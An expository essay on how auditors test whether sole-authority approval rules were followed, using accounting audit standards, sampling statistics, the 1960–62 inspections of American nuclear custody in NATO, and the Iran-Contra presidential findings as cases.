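# Auditing whether written sole-authority rules over dangerous capabilities were followed

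## What a sole-authority rule is and how an audit tests it afterwards

A sole-authority rule is a written rule that a hazardous capability may be used or released only with the approval of one named person or office, called the approver. The best-known example is the American rule that only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King’s Weapons* notes that this power is commonly called "sole authority". The rule has existed in writing since 1948, when the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, a paper that left the decision to the president. Similar rules govern some covert operations, some kinds of surveillance, the release of medicines and, more recently, the release of AI models by some of their developers.

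A sole-authority rule is easy to write, but reading it doesn't show whether people followed it. In a compliance audit, auditors try to determine afterwards whether they did. The auditors do not judge whether the rule or the decision was a good one.

### Why organisations choose one approver

Alexander Hamilton made the classic case for a single decision-maker in *Federalist 70*, his 1788 defence of a one-man presidency. He argued that one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than any larger number. Under a plural executive, he added, the public would lose its two best safeguards against the abuse of delegated power, because blame would be divided among several people and it would be harder to find out who had misbehaved. He admitted that his historical evidence was slight, writing that the experience of other nations would "afford little instruction", though he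 thought the quarrels of Rome's paired consuls counted against sharing power.

The point about finding out who misbehaved carries over directly to an audit. If only the director of a laboratory may approve a shipment, and a shipment went out, then either the director approved it or somebody broke the rule. If five people may approve it, the auditor has to question all five, and each can say that he thought another had signed. (The secrecy that Hamilton counted as an advantage is, for an auditor, mostly a nuisance.)

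When only one person can approve a request, that person's refusal is also final. Suppose instead that any one of three managers may approve it, and that each would wrongly approve one bad request in ten, independently of the others. Someone who asks each in turn until one agrees will get a bad request approved about 27% of the time, since $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$. With a single approver, the figure is 10%.

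A sole-authority rule creates a bottleneck. One person decides a single case faster than a committee would, but requests queue while that person is asleep, travelling or ill. Organisations usually respond by delegating, and practice then tends to drift from the written rule as a deputy signs for a week, then for routine cases, then for nearly everything. If the rule allows delegation, the auditor needs the document by which the approver delegated, with its dates and limits. If it does not, every signature by the deputy is a breach, even if the deputy has good judgment.

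Another drawback is that nobody may be able to check the approver. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), the president needs no concurrence from military advisers or Congress to order a nuclear launch. The advisers may give counsel, but they must then transmit and implement the order. The service's *Defense Primer* (2024) repeats this requirement. The rule therefore binds everyone except the person who holds the authority. An auditor who establishes that the president gave a valid order has fully answered the compliance question, even if the order was reckless.

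### Two-person rules, committees and locks

People often confuse sole authority with other arrangements for guarding dangerous things, and an auditor who does so will look for the wrong evidence.

A two-person rule governs who may be alone with a dangerous object. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule provides otherwise, and both must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* likewise aims to prevent any lone individual from having unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. These rules don't conflict with the president's sole authority to decide on use, because they apply to the people who handle the weapons.

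In the computer security version, two people must both approve a command before a system will execute it. *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, guidance reproduced by myctrl.tools, recommends that organisations consider rotating the pair to make collusion harder, and that they consider the risk of delay when safety calls for an immediate response. In the example above, two managers who must both agree pass only 1% of bad requests, but if each also wrongly refuses one good request in ten, the pair blocks 19% of the good ones.

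A committee decides by vote or consensus, so no single signature is enough, and the auditor checks quorum, votes and minutes. Many approvers have a committee to advise them, which can make it unclear who holds the authority. The authority is sole if the rule lets the approver overrule the committee. In that case, the committee's minutes are background to the approval and cannot replace it.

A technical lock works on the object itself. A permissive action link, for instance, is a device in a nuclear warhead that blocks the circuits that prepare it for arming until someone enters a code. The Department of Defense describes the purpose of these devices as delaying unauthorised acts while making authorised use easier. A lock accepts the correct code from anyone, so its log can be excellent evidence that a use took place, and when, but is weak evidence that the approver agreed.

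### Compliance, adequacy, design and operation

A compliance audit checks whether a rule was followed, while an adequacy review checks whether following it would reduce the risk enough. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which proposes outside compliance checks for AI developers, draws the same distinction. A laboratory can pass a compliance audit by obeying to the letter a rule under which a director with no training in biology approves every shipment. Another laboratory whose staff ignore an excellent rule would fail, even if by luck nothing leaks for years.

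The most developed standards for testing whether a control works come from accounting. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, auditors of many listed American companies examine internal control over financial reporting, meaning the procedures meant to keep the accounts accurate. The auditors follow standards written by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created. Under one of these standards, *AS 2201*, they test a control's design separately from its operation. A control is well designed if it would meet its objective when people with the necessary authority and competence carry it out as prescribed. It operates effectively if people with that authority and competence actually carry it out as prescribed.

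If the objective is that nothing ships without the director's prior approval, a rule that lets the director sign up to a week after a shipment is defective in design, because everyone can obey it while unapproved vials leave the building. If the rule requires a signature beforehand and staff skip it when a deadline is near, the defect is in operation. Assessing design is narrower than assessing adequacy, because the auditor accepts the objective and does not ask whether prior approval by this particular person makes anyone safer.

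The accounting model transfers poorly in one respect, because the auditor's opinion on internal control refers to a point in time, ordinarily the end of the financial year. The PCAOB allows the supporting evidence to cover less than the whole year, and if management replaces a bad control early enough for the auditor to test the new one, the auditor need not test the old one for that opinion. So a company could violate its approval procedure all spring, fix the problem in the summer and receive a clean opinion in December. An audit of a dangerous capability that worked this way would miss the releases that matter, which are the ones made in the spring. A better model is the separate requirement for auditors who want to rely on a control when they audit the accounts themselves. They need evidence that the control worked during the entire period of reliance.

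Tolerance for error is another difference. The PCAOB accepts that a control can count as effective despite some deviations, because internal control offers only reasonable assurance. That is acceptable for invoices, but when a single unapproved use could kill people, the auditor should report every deviation and leave others to decide how much it matters.

The PCAOB's rules on audit evidence can be used for sole-authority rules with little change. They rank the tests of a control from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking people is never enough on its own to conclude that a control is effective. Auditors also generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it is working. This difference is very large for a sole-authority rule, because a single unapproved use proves a breach, but auditors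 can't rule one out by collecting signed forms, however many there are.

The auditor must also be independent: he does not report to the approver, and neither his pay nor his appointment depends on what he finds. Outsiders have no good reason to rely on an audit by an employee whom the approver can dismiss, even if the work is careful.

### Five failures of approval

A laboratory that holds a dangerous virus might have a rule that no vial may leave without the director's prior written approval. Approval under such a rule can fail because it is missing, late, given by the wrong person, given for something other than what was done, or based on false or incomplete information.

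1. Missing: a courier collects a vial on Monday, and nobody ever asked the director.
2. Late: the vial leaves on Monday, and the director signs the form on Thursday.
3. Wrong person: the deputy signs while the director is on holiday, although the rule makes no provision for a deputy.
4. Something other than what was done: the director approves two vials for a university, and the courier takes five.
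5. False or incomplete information: the director approves a shipment because the form lists the recipient as licensed, and the scientist who filled it in knew that the licence had lapsed.

These need quite different evidence. The approval file may be enough to catch the deputy's signature, if the auditor has also read the rule. To catch late approval, he needs a reliable date for the shipment and some assurance that nobody backdated the form. Only a record of what the courier actually carried will reveal the five vials. False information is the hardest to detect, because the form, the signature and the shipment all agree, so the auditor has to check the facts behind them (here, by asking the licensing authority). He should also compare the form with what people knew at the time. If nobody knew the licence had lapsed, the director still approved on false information, but this points to a careless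 check rather than the deceit suggested by the scientist's silence.

### Why the auditor has to start from the uses

An auditor cannot find a missing approval by examining the approval file, no matter how much care or time he takes. The file may hold 40 signed forms, all in order, but a vial that left without approval would have no form there.

Accountants have the same problem with unrecorded transactions. The PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, states that auditors cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and that they should sample from a source that includes what the records may lack. An auditor who suspects that a company shipped goods without recording the sales should sample the shipping documents.

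A completeness test for approvals starts from every actual use or release and looks for its approval, instead of starting from the approvals on file. In the laboratory, the auditor might obtain the courier's invoices and find 43 collections against 40 forms, which leaves at least three vials to explain. He has to match each collection to its own form by date, contents and destination. Comparing totals is not enough, because 40 forms and 40 collections would also agree if the laboratory had cancelled one approved shipment and sent an unapproved one.

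It also helps to check that every form has a matching collection. A form without one may only mean that the shipment was cancelled, but it may also mean that the laboratory uses a second courier nobody mentioned, which would make the list of uses incomplete. The best lists come from people who had no stake in the approval, so a courier's billing department is a better source than a dispatch log kept by the staff who fill in the forms.

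Failing to find an approval is not conclusive proof that none was given. PCAOB gives the example of a payment that was properly authorised but lacks evidence of the required approval. But when auditors testing a control cannot check a selected item by the planned procedure or a suitable alternative, they should ordinarily count it as a deviation. This default suits sole-authority rules well, because an unwritten approval already breaches a rule that requires a written one, and even where the rule doesn't require writing, the organisation should be able to produce some evidence from the time.

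### What a clean sample proves

When a capability has been used thousands of times, an auditor may test only a sample of those uses. Sampling is also used outside audits of financial accounts. PCAOB's *AT Section 601 paragraph 48*, a now-superseded provision on compliance engagements, referred practitioners to the guidance on audit sampling.

Let $p$ be the true share of uses in which the approval failed. The chance that one randomly chosen use is clean is $1-p$, and the chance that $n$ of them are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a wholly clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

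$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Uses sampled, all clean | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | about 53% |
| 25 | about 11% |
| 59 | about 5% |
| 299 | about 1% |

So 25 clean uses are still compatible with failure in one use out of ten. The figure for 59 agrees with the example that PCAOB gives, in which a sample of 60 without deviations supports a tolerable rate of 5%. A single failure among those 60 would raise the upper limit to nearly 8%. (None of this means that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below the limit. It means that, if the rate were above it, a clean sample would be an unlikely piece of luck.)

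The formula holds only if the auditor samples at random from a complete list of uses, the list is much longer than the sample, and the auditor recognises every failure in the sample. The last assumption is optimistic when the approver acted on false information. If the auditor would notice only half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after finding none in 59 uses doubles from about 5% to about 10%.

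The calculation is close to useless when there are few uses. A company that releases four models in a year and has all four approvals in order gets an upper limit of 53%, which is too high to help predict whether the fifth release will follow the rule. The auditor doesn't need the formula to assess the year itself, because he can examine all four releases and report what he found.

When the list of uses is long, a failure rate is also often the wrong thing to measure. If exactly one of 1,000 uses went ahead without approval, a random sample of 59 will miss it 94% of the time. That risk is acceptable in an audit of expense claims. But where one unapproved use could be catastrophic, the auditor should check every use against its approval and sample only for slower work, such as verifying the information behind each form.

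A use left off the list cannot be selected, so the upper limit covers only listed uses, however large the sample. People who knowingly break a rule also have the most reason to keep the use off the list. The PCAOB acknowledges that collusion or improper override by management can circumvent internal control, and the approver is often a senior manager. The auditor's best defence is to build the list from several sources that no one person controls. If the organisation refuses access to those sources, the auditor should probably follow the accounting rule for restrictions on an auditor's work, which is to decline to give an opinion or withdraw.

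## Nuclear weapons: the 1960 inspection of American custody in NATO

American presidents have held sole authority over nuclear weapons since August 1945. The commanders who bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki had a standing order that let them drop each bomb as it became ready. On 10 August, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, reported that another bomb would soon be available. George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, replied that nobody was to release it over Japan without express authority from President Harry Truman. In 1948, NSC-30 made the same principle national policy.

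The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 added a physical safeguard. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the Act gave custody of atomic weapons to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and allowed the president to transfer them to the armed forces. A general acting on his own initiative would therefore first have had to get a bomb from the Commission.

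The military objected that it couldn't be ready for war with bombs it didn't hold, and the commission's scientists answered that soldiers couldn't maintain such complicated devices. In 1952 the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the divided responsibility harmed the national interest. Dean (1952), replying for the commission, called this "an assertion unsupported by evidence". But the commission gradually lost the argument. In 1961 Belk forwarded a paper to the White House showing that presidential directives had left less than 10% of the stockpile in the commission's control (*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*).

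### Why custody mattered more once allies had the missiles

In December 1957 NATO's heads of government agreed to stock American nuclear weapons in Europe for use by allied forces. The ally would supply the aircraft or missile and its crew, and Americans would keep the warhead until they received a release order through the American chain of command. German pilots and Italian missile crews did not take orders from the American president, so he had authority over their use of the weapons only through American custody.

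At first this was fairly easy to check. The warheads sat in storage bunkers called igloos, under exclusive American control, and would stay there unless fighting broke out, according to National Security Archive notes reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*. But commanders also wanted weapons that could launch within minutes, so Americans began to fit bombs to allied aircraft on "quick reaction alert" and warheads to allied missiles. The Thor missiles in Britain and the Jupiters in Italy had a "two-key" system, in which an American officer and an allied officer each controlled a key needed for launch.

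The State Department lawyer John Pender noted that the written agreements with the allies made custody an American responsibility without defining how the Americans would exercise control. But the Defense Department had testified to Congress in 1958 that the nuclear components would stay separate from the aircraft or missile, as Ramey pointed out in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*. Ramey was executive director of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw nuclear matters. He complained that the department had officially disclosed the two-key system only when the committee asked, although the law required it to keep the committee fully and currently informed.

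No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, so a completeness test has no uses to start from. An auditor could have reported "no unapproved uses" every year, even if an allied squadron could have taken off with an American bomb on any night. The auditor had to examine custody to find out who could have used a weapon without the president's approval.

### Who went, and what they saw

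The State Department was the first to attempt an inspection. It had assured the Soviet government that the United States kept exclusive custody of the weapons, and its officials expected Congress to question them about it. In the summer of 1960 they sent John Millar to look at typical sites, but he got no further than Paris because General Lauris Norstad, who commanded both NATO's forces in Europe and the American forces there, objected to a unilateral American inspection of NATO bases. Norstad may have had a fair diplomatic point, since allies could resent an investigation on their own soil, but he was also the officer responsible for the custody that Millar had been sent to check.

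Norstad's position later softened, or at least became less clear. State Department papers from February 1961 describe a message in which he asked for a government decision on whether inspection was necessary, who should do it and how. He took no stand against it. Pender wanted his department to visit a sample of installations periodically, because he thought nobody could judge the new arrangements without seeing them.

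In November and December 1960, five members of the Joint Committee toured the sites: Representatives Chet Holifield, Wayne Aspinall, Craig Hosmer and Jack Westland, and Senator Wallace Bennett. They visited more than fifteen nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, according to Holifield's letter to President Kennedy for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961). John Graham, the Atomic Energy Commission's acting chairman, accompanied them. Consultants from the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories helped prepare the report, and all five members endorsed it.

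The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962) contains Holifield's description of what they had found, given at a closed hearing with General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He said the Americans had the technical custody the law called for but very little real custody, because for practical purposes they had turned the weapons over to friendly nations. He was especially concerned about the alert aircraft, which stood on the runway with their weapons aboard. He said the Defense Department had delegated responsibility for securing those weapons, and even possession of them, to a foreign nation. At one base the staff depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris, and an order to release a weapon or hold fire would have travelled over those lines.

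State Department officials who summarised the report listed nine operational problems, including weak protection against sabotage at an Italian Jupiter site, poor communications and too few Americans trained to deal with an accident. The inspectors wanted at least two American custodians with every weapon in transit, even if the host country provided guards, and separate American vehicles to evacuate warheads in an emergency. They opposed building five Jupiter sites in Turkey, which they considered vulnerable and politically risky, and suggested missile submarines instead.

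In his letter to Kennedy, Holifield warned of unauthorised use and accidental detonation under what he called the "fictional" custody system. The word also appears in the State Department's summary, where officials were quoting the committee. Those officials were critical of the report and thought the committee's members had gone to Europe with preconceptions about loose custody and had found "what many of them hoped to find".

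This complaint has some merit. Ramey had already written about custody "fictions" between the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department, and had asked whether the same fictions now applied to allies. The committee also saw itself as the guardian of civilian control, and Graham's commission had spent a decade losing custody to the military. But none of the inspectors reported to Norstad or to the president, so they had the independence from both that an audit requires.

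The legal significance of what the inspectors saw on the runway was less clear. Holifield told Lemnitzer that the Atomic Energy Act never used the word "custody", only "transfer" and "possession". He thought that possession of some weapons had in effect passed to allies, and that Congress should consider changing the law rather than tolerate an "illegal fiction". The Eisenhower administration had resisted a change. In December 1960 its officials told the committee that a law providing for joint possession would limit American freedom of action.

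### The Joint Chiefs' reply and a second visit

In a 1961 paper, the Joint Chiefs found the arrangements satisfactory and saw no need for changes, as Pender reported in the State Department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961). They argued that security had to be weighed against readiness for war, trust between allies, military discipline and legal requirements, and they considered the weapons adequately safe given operational demands. Pender replied that this made everything relative, since nobody could tell from it where the military had cut corners. He also noticed that the Chiefs wrote that the American custodians could destroy weapons about to fall into enemy hands, but gave no such assurance about seizure by allies.

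According to the notes in OpEdNews, a task force under General Earle Partridge found the safeguards adequate for weapons under American control but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy that the task force had not really concentrated on the security of the weapons.

The Chiefs' argument has some merit, because a weapon that takes too long to release may be destroyed on the ground, and an enemy who knows this has less reason to fear it. Whether strict custody was worth these risks is a question for an adequacy review. The argument doesn't show that Americans had the control over the weapons that the government claimed they had.

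Better evidence came in April 1962, when nine officials from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission surveyed ten facilities. Three observers joined them: Pender and another official from the State Department, and a member of the Joint Committee's staff. The resulting State Department report, *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), gives the most detailed account of how custody worked in practice.

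At a Jupiter launch position, three missiles stood upright with their warheads attached, ready to launch within fifteen minutes. One American custodian normally patrolled inside the fence to keep all three warheads under "surveillance". An American officer in the launch van wore the keys that unlocked the missiles for final preparation. Allied personnel controlled the gate and supplied the guards. The briefers stressed that the custodian was not a guard, and he carried a pistol only to protect himself.

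The Americans could not reach the Jupiter warheads unless allied crews lowered the missiles to the ground. An evacuation would have taken about 45 hours, assuming enough cargo aircraft came from elsewhere. The inspection report therefore called American custody of these warheads "essentially symbolic". It also warned that allied forces could easily take weapons already fitted to their aircraft or missiles, and that the United States had no effective plan to prevent this.

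This contradicted the government's own legal argument. In August 1961 State and Defense lawyers had defended the arrangements partly by arguing that Americans controlled access to the weapons and were responsible for guarding them. The survey found that Americans did neither at the Air Force sites. The lawyers may well have reasoned correctly from the description they had, but it was wrong, and checking the legal memorandum against the statute would not have revealed the error.

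Pender was not a neutral observer, having argued for more than a year that his department should inspect the sites. But his main observations were about who stood at the gate, who held the keys and who operated the lifting equipment, and the Defense officials travelling with him could have corrected these. The survey was also limited because senior officers asked the visitors to restrict their conversations with allied personnel, so that the allies would not think they were under investigation. Since allied soldiers did the guarding, this cut the survey off from some of its best witnesses.

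The American headquarters in Europe also had no independent inspection programme. It conducted general surveys and satisfied itself that the commanders below it ran adequate inspections. The outside visits do seem to have done some good. Later in 1962, Holifield told Lemnitzer that inspectors had recently found great improvement in weapon security and the selection of custodians, though he still thought the underlying fiction remained.

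### From the inspectors' report to electronic locks

The inspectors' most lasting recommendation was an electronic lock with a master control in American hands. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who advised the committee, suggested it in case someone seized a weapon or allied officers staged what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt". The lock became the permissive action link. In an early version, a team of two would connect a decoder to the weapon by cable and enter a four-digit code.

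Kennedy's administration largely held back new deployments to allied forces while it studied the problem, then resumed them before the locks were ready. According to *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), the record of a meeting on 1 May, officials planned to send about 1,000 more warheads to Europe, bringing the total for allied forces to roughly 1,580 by July. They told Holifield that they would not fit locks before the deployment, though the Jupiters would have top priority afterwards. They were also reluctant to publicise how custody worked on the alert aircraft until the locks had made custody more effective, which was close to admitting that the inspectors were right.

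On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered the government to procure locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had laid out five options, according to the notes in OpEdNews. The narrowest covered only the Jupiters and the weapons on allied alert aircraft. Kennedy chose the broadest, which would also guard against a mentally disturbed individual or an American commander who fired too early in a crisis. The administration asked Congress for $23.3 million to develop and produce the locks. In March 1963 an order listed in the President and the Bomb's *Document Library* gave the project the highest national priority.

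The committee that had proposed the locks thought this went too far. Holifield told Lemnitzer that locks on weapons aboard American ships were unnecessary and might cause delay. Lemnitzer agreed that locks were useful in some places, but worried that American troops could be unable to use their own weapons if an explosion destroyed a headquarters or cut communications. Both men were thinking mainly about misuse by allies and gave little weight to the possibility that an American officer might act without the president, although Truman's order had been addressed to American officers.

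Pender had already recognised in 1961 that a lock helps prevent unauthorised use of a weapon (control) but doesn't physically guard it (custody). Thieves could still carry off a locked bomb and study it.

He also distinguished mechanical locks from electronic ones. A mechanical lock would stop allies from using a weapon they had seized, but would do little to stop American commanders from firing too soon. An electronic lock, operated remotely and independent of the existing communications network, could prevent both. In principle, the president himself might control the final arming.

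That last possibility depends on where the codes are. If the president's staff hold them and send them only with his order, the lock comes close to enforcing sole authority. If a commander in Europe keeps them in his safe, the lock only prevents use without the commander's approval, and everyone else has to trust him to wait for the president's order. An auditor would therefore need the logs from the locks, a record of who held the codes on each date, and a list of the weapons without locks. The Davy Crockett, a small battlefield weapon fired from a recoilless gun, had no lock because the locks were too heavy for it.

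The locks also did not ensure that the approver knew how the system worked. In November 1965 the New York Times reported that President Johnson and other senior officials had at times been largely unaware of the specific arrangements with allies, though Johnson knew about the general programme. The story, relayed in the N.Z. Press Association's *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, relied on unnamed people close to the weapons programme, so it should be treated with some caution. If it was right, Johnson was responsible for a system whose working details his subordinates had settled.

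### Eisenhower's advance authorisations

The rule also had a secret exception. In May 1957 President Eisenhower authorised military commanders to use nuclear weapons in defence against an attack if there was clearly no time to obtain a decision from the president or someone empowered to act for him. He gave this authority in advance because a Soviet attack might kill the president or cut his communications before he could give an order. Detailed instructions followed in 1959.

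These documents remained secret for decades. The public rule was that only the president could order the use of nuclear weapons, but the rule in force also allowed their use under conditional orders he had already given. In January 1961, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a commander who faced substantial Soviet military action and couldn't reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

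Suppose that an American commander had used a nuclear weapon against an attacking force in 1960, after failing to reach Washington. An auditor who knew only the public rule would have concluded that the wrong person had approved its use. If he had also seen Eisenhower's instructions, he might have found no breach. But because the delegated authority depended on the circumstances, he would first have had to establish whether an attack was under way, whether the instructions covered the weapon and target, and whether there had really been no time to reach the president. A commander who never tried to call would have broken the rule even if he held a valid delegation.

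Pender was most disturbed by the impression, from the Joint Chiefs' paper, that units under attack would fire almost automatically, without waiting for the president. His memorandum doesn't mention Eisenhower's instructions, and a reader who hasn't seen them can't tell how much of what alarmed him was expected disobedience and how much was authority the president had already granted. Firing "almost automatically" would probably have gone beyond the instructions in some cases, since they applied only in emergencies when nobody could obtain a decision in time.

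The auditor therefore has to read every delegation before he judges any use. He should ask both the president's office and each commander for them, because a commander may be relying on a letter that the president's staff have forgotten or revoked. He should also check whether any delegation lets its holder delegate further, and read the orders that passed between headquarters. In 1961, according to the notes in OpEdNews, units with nuclear weapons had instructions not to fire without specific authority from the American commander in Europe. An order from him would have met those instructions, but an auditor would still have had to trace it back to a presidential decision or delegation. As with presidential approval of covert action, very few people may have seen the document that determines whether a use was authorized.

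### Outside checks today

Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977 and divided its work among other committees. The armed services committees now oversee nuclear forces, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews nuclear weapons programmes. Within the Defense Department, the military services and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency inspect how units secure and handle the weapons. Inspectors can test whether a crew follows its procedures after receiving a valid order, but they have no role in examining how the president decided to give that order.

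In July 2021 the department's Inspector General announced an evaluation of the emergency satchel, the case that an aide carries so that the president can order a nuclear strike while away from the White House. The evaluation was to examine whether officials would learn that the satchel had been lost, stolen or compromised, and how they would respond. Such an evaluation covers the equipment for giving an order and would not reveal whether a president had delegated his authority or to whom.

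The Inspector General is also less independent of the approver than Holifield's group was, although the office reports to Congress as well as to the secretary of defense. The president can remove the Inspector General, as Donald Trump did in January 2025, but could not have dismissed the five members of Congress who toured the bases in 1960.

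## Covert action: the presidential findings of the Iran-Contra affair

The president must also personally approve covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the United States hides its role. This approval is called a finding because the president has to find that the operation is important to national security. It is usually a signed document, which an auditor can look for.

In 1985 and 1986 Ronald Reagan's administration secretly sold missiles to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. His staff spent some of the profits on the contras, rebels in Nicaragua whose military funding Congress had cut off. Investigators later tried to establish what Reagan had approved and when, but his national security adviser had torn up one of the presidential findings.

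### What the law left open

The Hughes-Ryan Amendment became law on 30 December 1974. According to Counsel Stack's *22 U.S.C. § 2422*, it prohibited spending on CIA operations, other than intelligence gathering, unless the president had found them important to national security.

The amendment did not require the president to put the finding in writing. Reagan's own executive order and directive required written findings for all covert operations, according to the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987). The finding had to come before the CIA acted, but the amendment didn't specify whether the president could cure a breach by signing one afterwards.

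The rules on telling Congress were looser still. A 1980 law required the president to notify the two intelligence committees before significant operations, or eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances. But another clause covered operations without advance notice, and required only that he inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and give his reasons. Attorney General Edwin Meese concluded that the president could act without telling anyone in Congress beforehand. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel who investigated possible crimes in the affair, preferred to read the law as requiring the president to tell at least the eight leaders in good time. But he accepted in the Office of Independent Counsel's *President Reagan* that Meese's view was not frivolous.

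### The November flight and the three findings

Israel made the first deliveries in August and September 1985, sending Iran about 500 American-made TOW antitank missiles, which the United States would replace, and one hostage was released. The staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that advises the president on foreign and defence policy, handled the American side without the CIA.

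The CIA became involved in November, when Israel tried to send HAWK anti-aircraft missiles to Iran. The Tower Commission (1987), a three-member board Reagan appointed to review the affair, reconstructed what happened. On 17 or 18 November the Israeli defence minister telephoned Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, about a problem with the shipment. McFarlane passed the problem to Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North of the National Security Council staff. Late on 21 November a foreign government refused landing clearance, and North asked Duane Clarridge of the CIA for help. The agency failed to get the clearance, so Clarridge put North's associate Richard Secord, a retired general, in touch with a CIA-owned airline. On 25 November an aircraft left Europe for Iran with 18 missiles, but no hostages were released in return.

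The CIA then asked for a finding to cover its earlier actions, and its general counsel, Stanley Sporkin, drafted one that ratified them. John Poindexter, who had just replaced McFarlane, testified that Reagan signed it on 5 December.

On 6 January 1986 Reagan signed another finding, for future sales through Israel. His chief of staff, Donald Regan, thought the president might have signed that draft in error, and Reagan didn't remember signing it. The version he signed on 17 January added only the words "and third parties", but Poindexter's covering memorandum changed the plan so that the CIA would buy 4,000 TOWs from the Pentagon and transfer them directly to Iran. Reagan told the commission that he had been briefed on the memorandum but had not read it.

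Poindexter kept the three findings in one envelope and, according to the Office of Independent Counsel's *Paul B. Thompson*, did not distribute copies to the State Department, the Pentagon or the CIA through the usual channels. The press exposed the arms sales on 3 November 1986. On 21 November, Meese telephoned Poindexter to say he wanted his people to look at the files. Later that day, Poindexter's military assistant, Paul Thompson, brought him the envelope, and Poindexter tore up the December finding and put it in the burn basket. He testified that he had thought the finding politically embarrassing because it made the whole initiative look like an arms-for-hostages trade.

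### Which approvals failed

| Event | Approval | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| TOW shipments, August–September 1985 | Oral, probably in advance | Missing, under Reagan's own rule on writing |
| CIA help with the HAWK flight, November 1985 | Finding of 5 December | Late |
| Direct arms sales, February–October 1986 | Finding of 17 January | None on its face, though nobody told Congress |
| Use of the profits for the contras | Poindexter's | Wrong person, and outside the finding's purposes |
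| North's wider supply operation for the contras | None in writing | Missing |

The November flight is the hardest to classify. In December 1986 Charles Cooper, a senior Justice Department lawyer, argued that Reagan had approved it orally in advance and that this was enough for Hughes-Ryan. Oral approval may have been enough for the statute, but it still broke Reagan's own directive. Walsh also found no evidence that Reagan knew beforehand that the CIA would take part. If Reagan had approved only an Israeli shipment, his approval did not cover what the CIA did. Cooper was also writing a year after the event, and according to the Office of Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary*, the department's defence of the 1985 shipments did not match the advice Reagan had received at the time.

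Reagan, who had the authority to approve the sales, signed the written finding of 17 January before they took place. It listed three purposes: a more moderate government in Iran, intelligence, and the release of hostages. It did not mention funding the contras. Poindexter testified that he authorised the "diversion" of money from the sales to the contras and never told Reagan. If so, Reagan kept approving the sales without knowing where some of the money went. He authorised a mission to Tehran in May 1986 and, as Regan recalled, another 500 TOWs in October.

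Tearing up the December finding made a late approval look like a missing one, though it was not itself a failure of approval. A congressional staff report described in the Los Angeles Times' *Casey Misled Panel on Iran, Report Claims* dated the CIA's authorisation to January 1986. The staff correctly identified a breach but mistook late approval for missing approval.

An auditor could have tested for completeness by starting from the missiles and checking whether a finding covered each one. *Report to the Chairman, Senate and House Select Committees* (1987), reproduced by Iran Watch, puts the Pentagon's transfers to the CIA under the January finding at 2,008 TOWs. This total matches the 1,000 sent to Iran in February, the 508 sent to Israel in May and the 500 sent to Israel in the autumn. If the auditor had checked only these missiles, he would have found them all covered by a finding but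 missed the 1985 shipments, which came from Israeli stocks. The 508 were replacements, however, and asking what they replaced would have led him to the earlier sales.

### Reconstructing the approvals

Meese conducted his inquiry over the weekend that began on 21 November. The congressional committees criticised him for interviewing senior officials alone and without taking notes, and for leaving the council's files unprotected while people altered or destroyed many of them. His aides did find a memorandum in North's office that described the diversion.

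The Tower Commission worked for three months, interviewing more than 80 witnesses and drawing on internal electronic messages, meeting notes and extracts from Reagan's diary. But Poindexter, North and Secord refused to appear. The commission asked Reagan to order Poindexter and North, both military officers, to appear, and he declined. An order might not have produced much, since both were invoking their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. The commission was not independent in the sense an audit requires, because Reagan, the approver, had appointed it and received its report.

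The congressional committees could compel testimony by granting immunity. In May 1987, in a closed session with their staff, Poindexter became the first witness to reveal that he had destroyed the December finding. The CIA had already given the committees its unsigned draft, which preserved the wording but couldn't prove that Reagan had signed the finding. The evidence that he had signed it was Poindexter's testimony and an indication that the CIA had learned of the signature at the time. North later testified that he had watched Poindexter destroy the document. Thompson had denied in April that he knew of any such finding, but in June he remembered seeing Poindexter rip up a document.

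The immunity undermined the prosecutions. According to the National Archives, an appeals panel vacated North's convictions because immunised testimony had tainted his trial, and also vacated Poindexter's.

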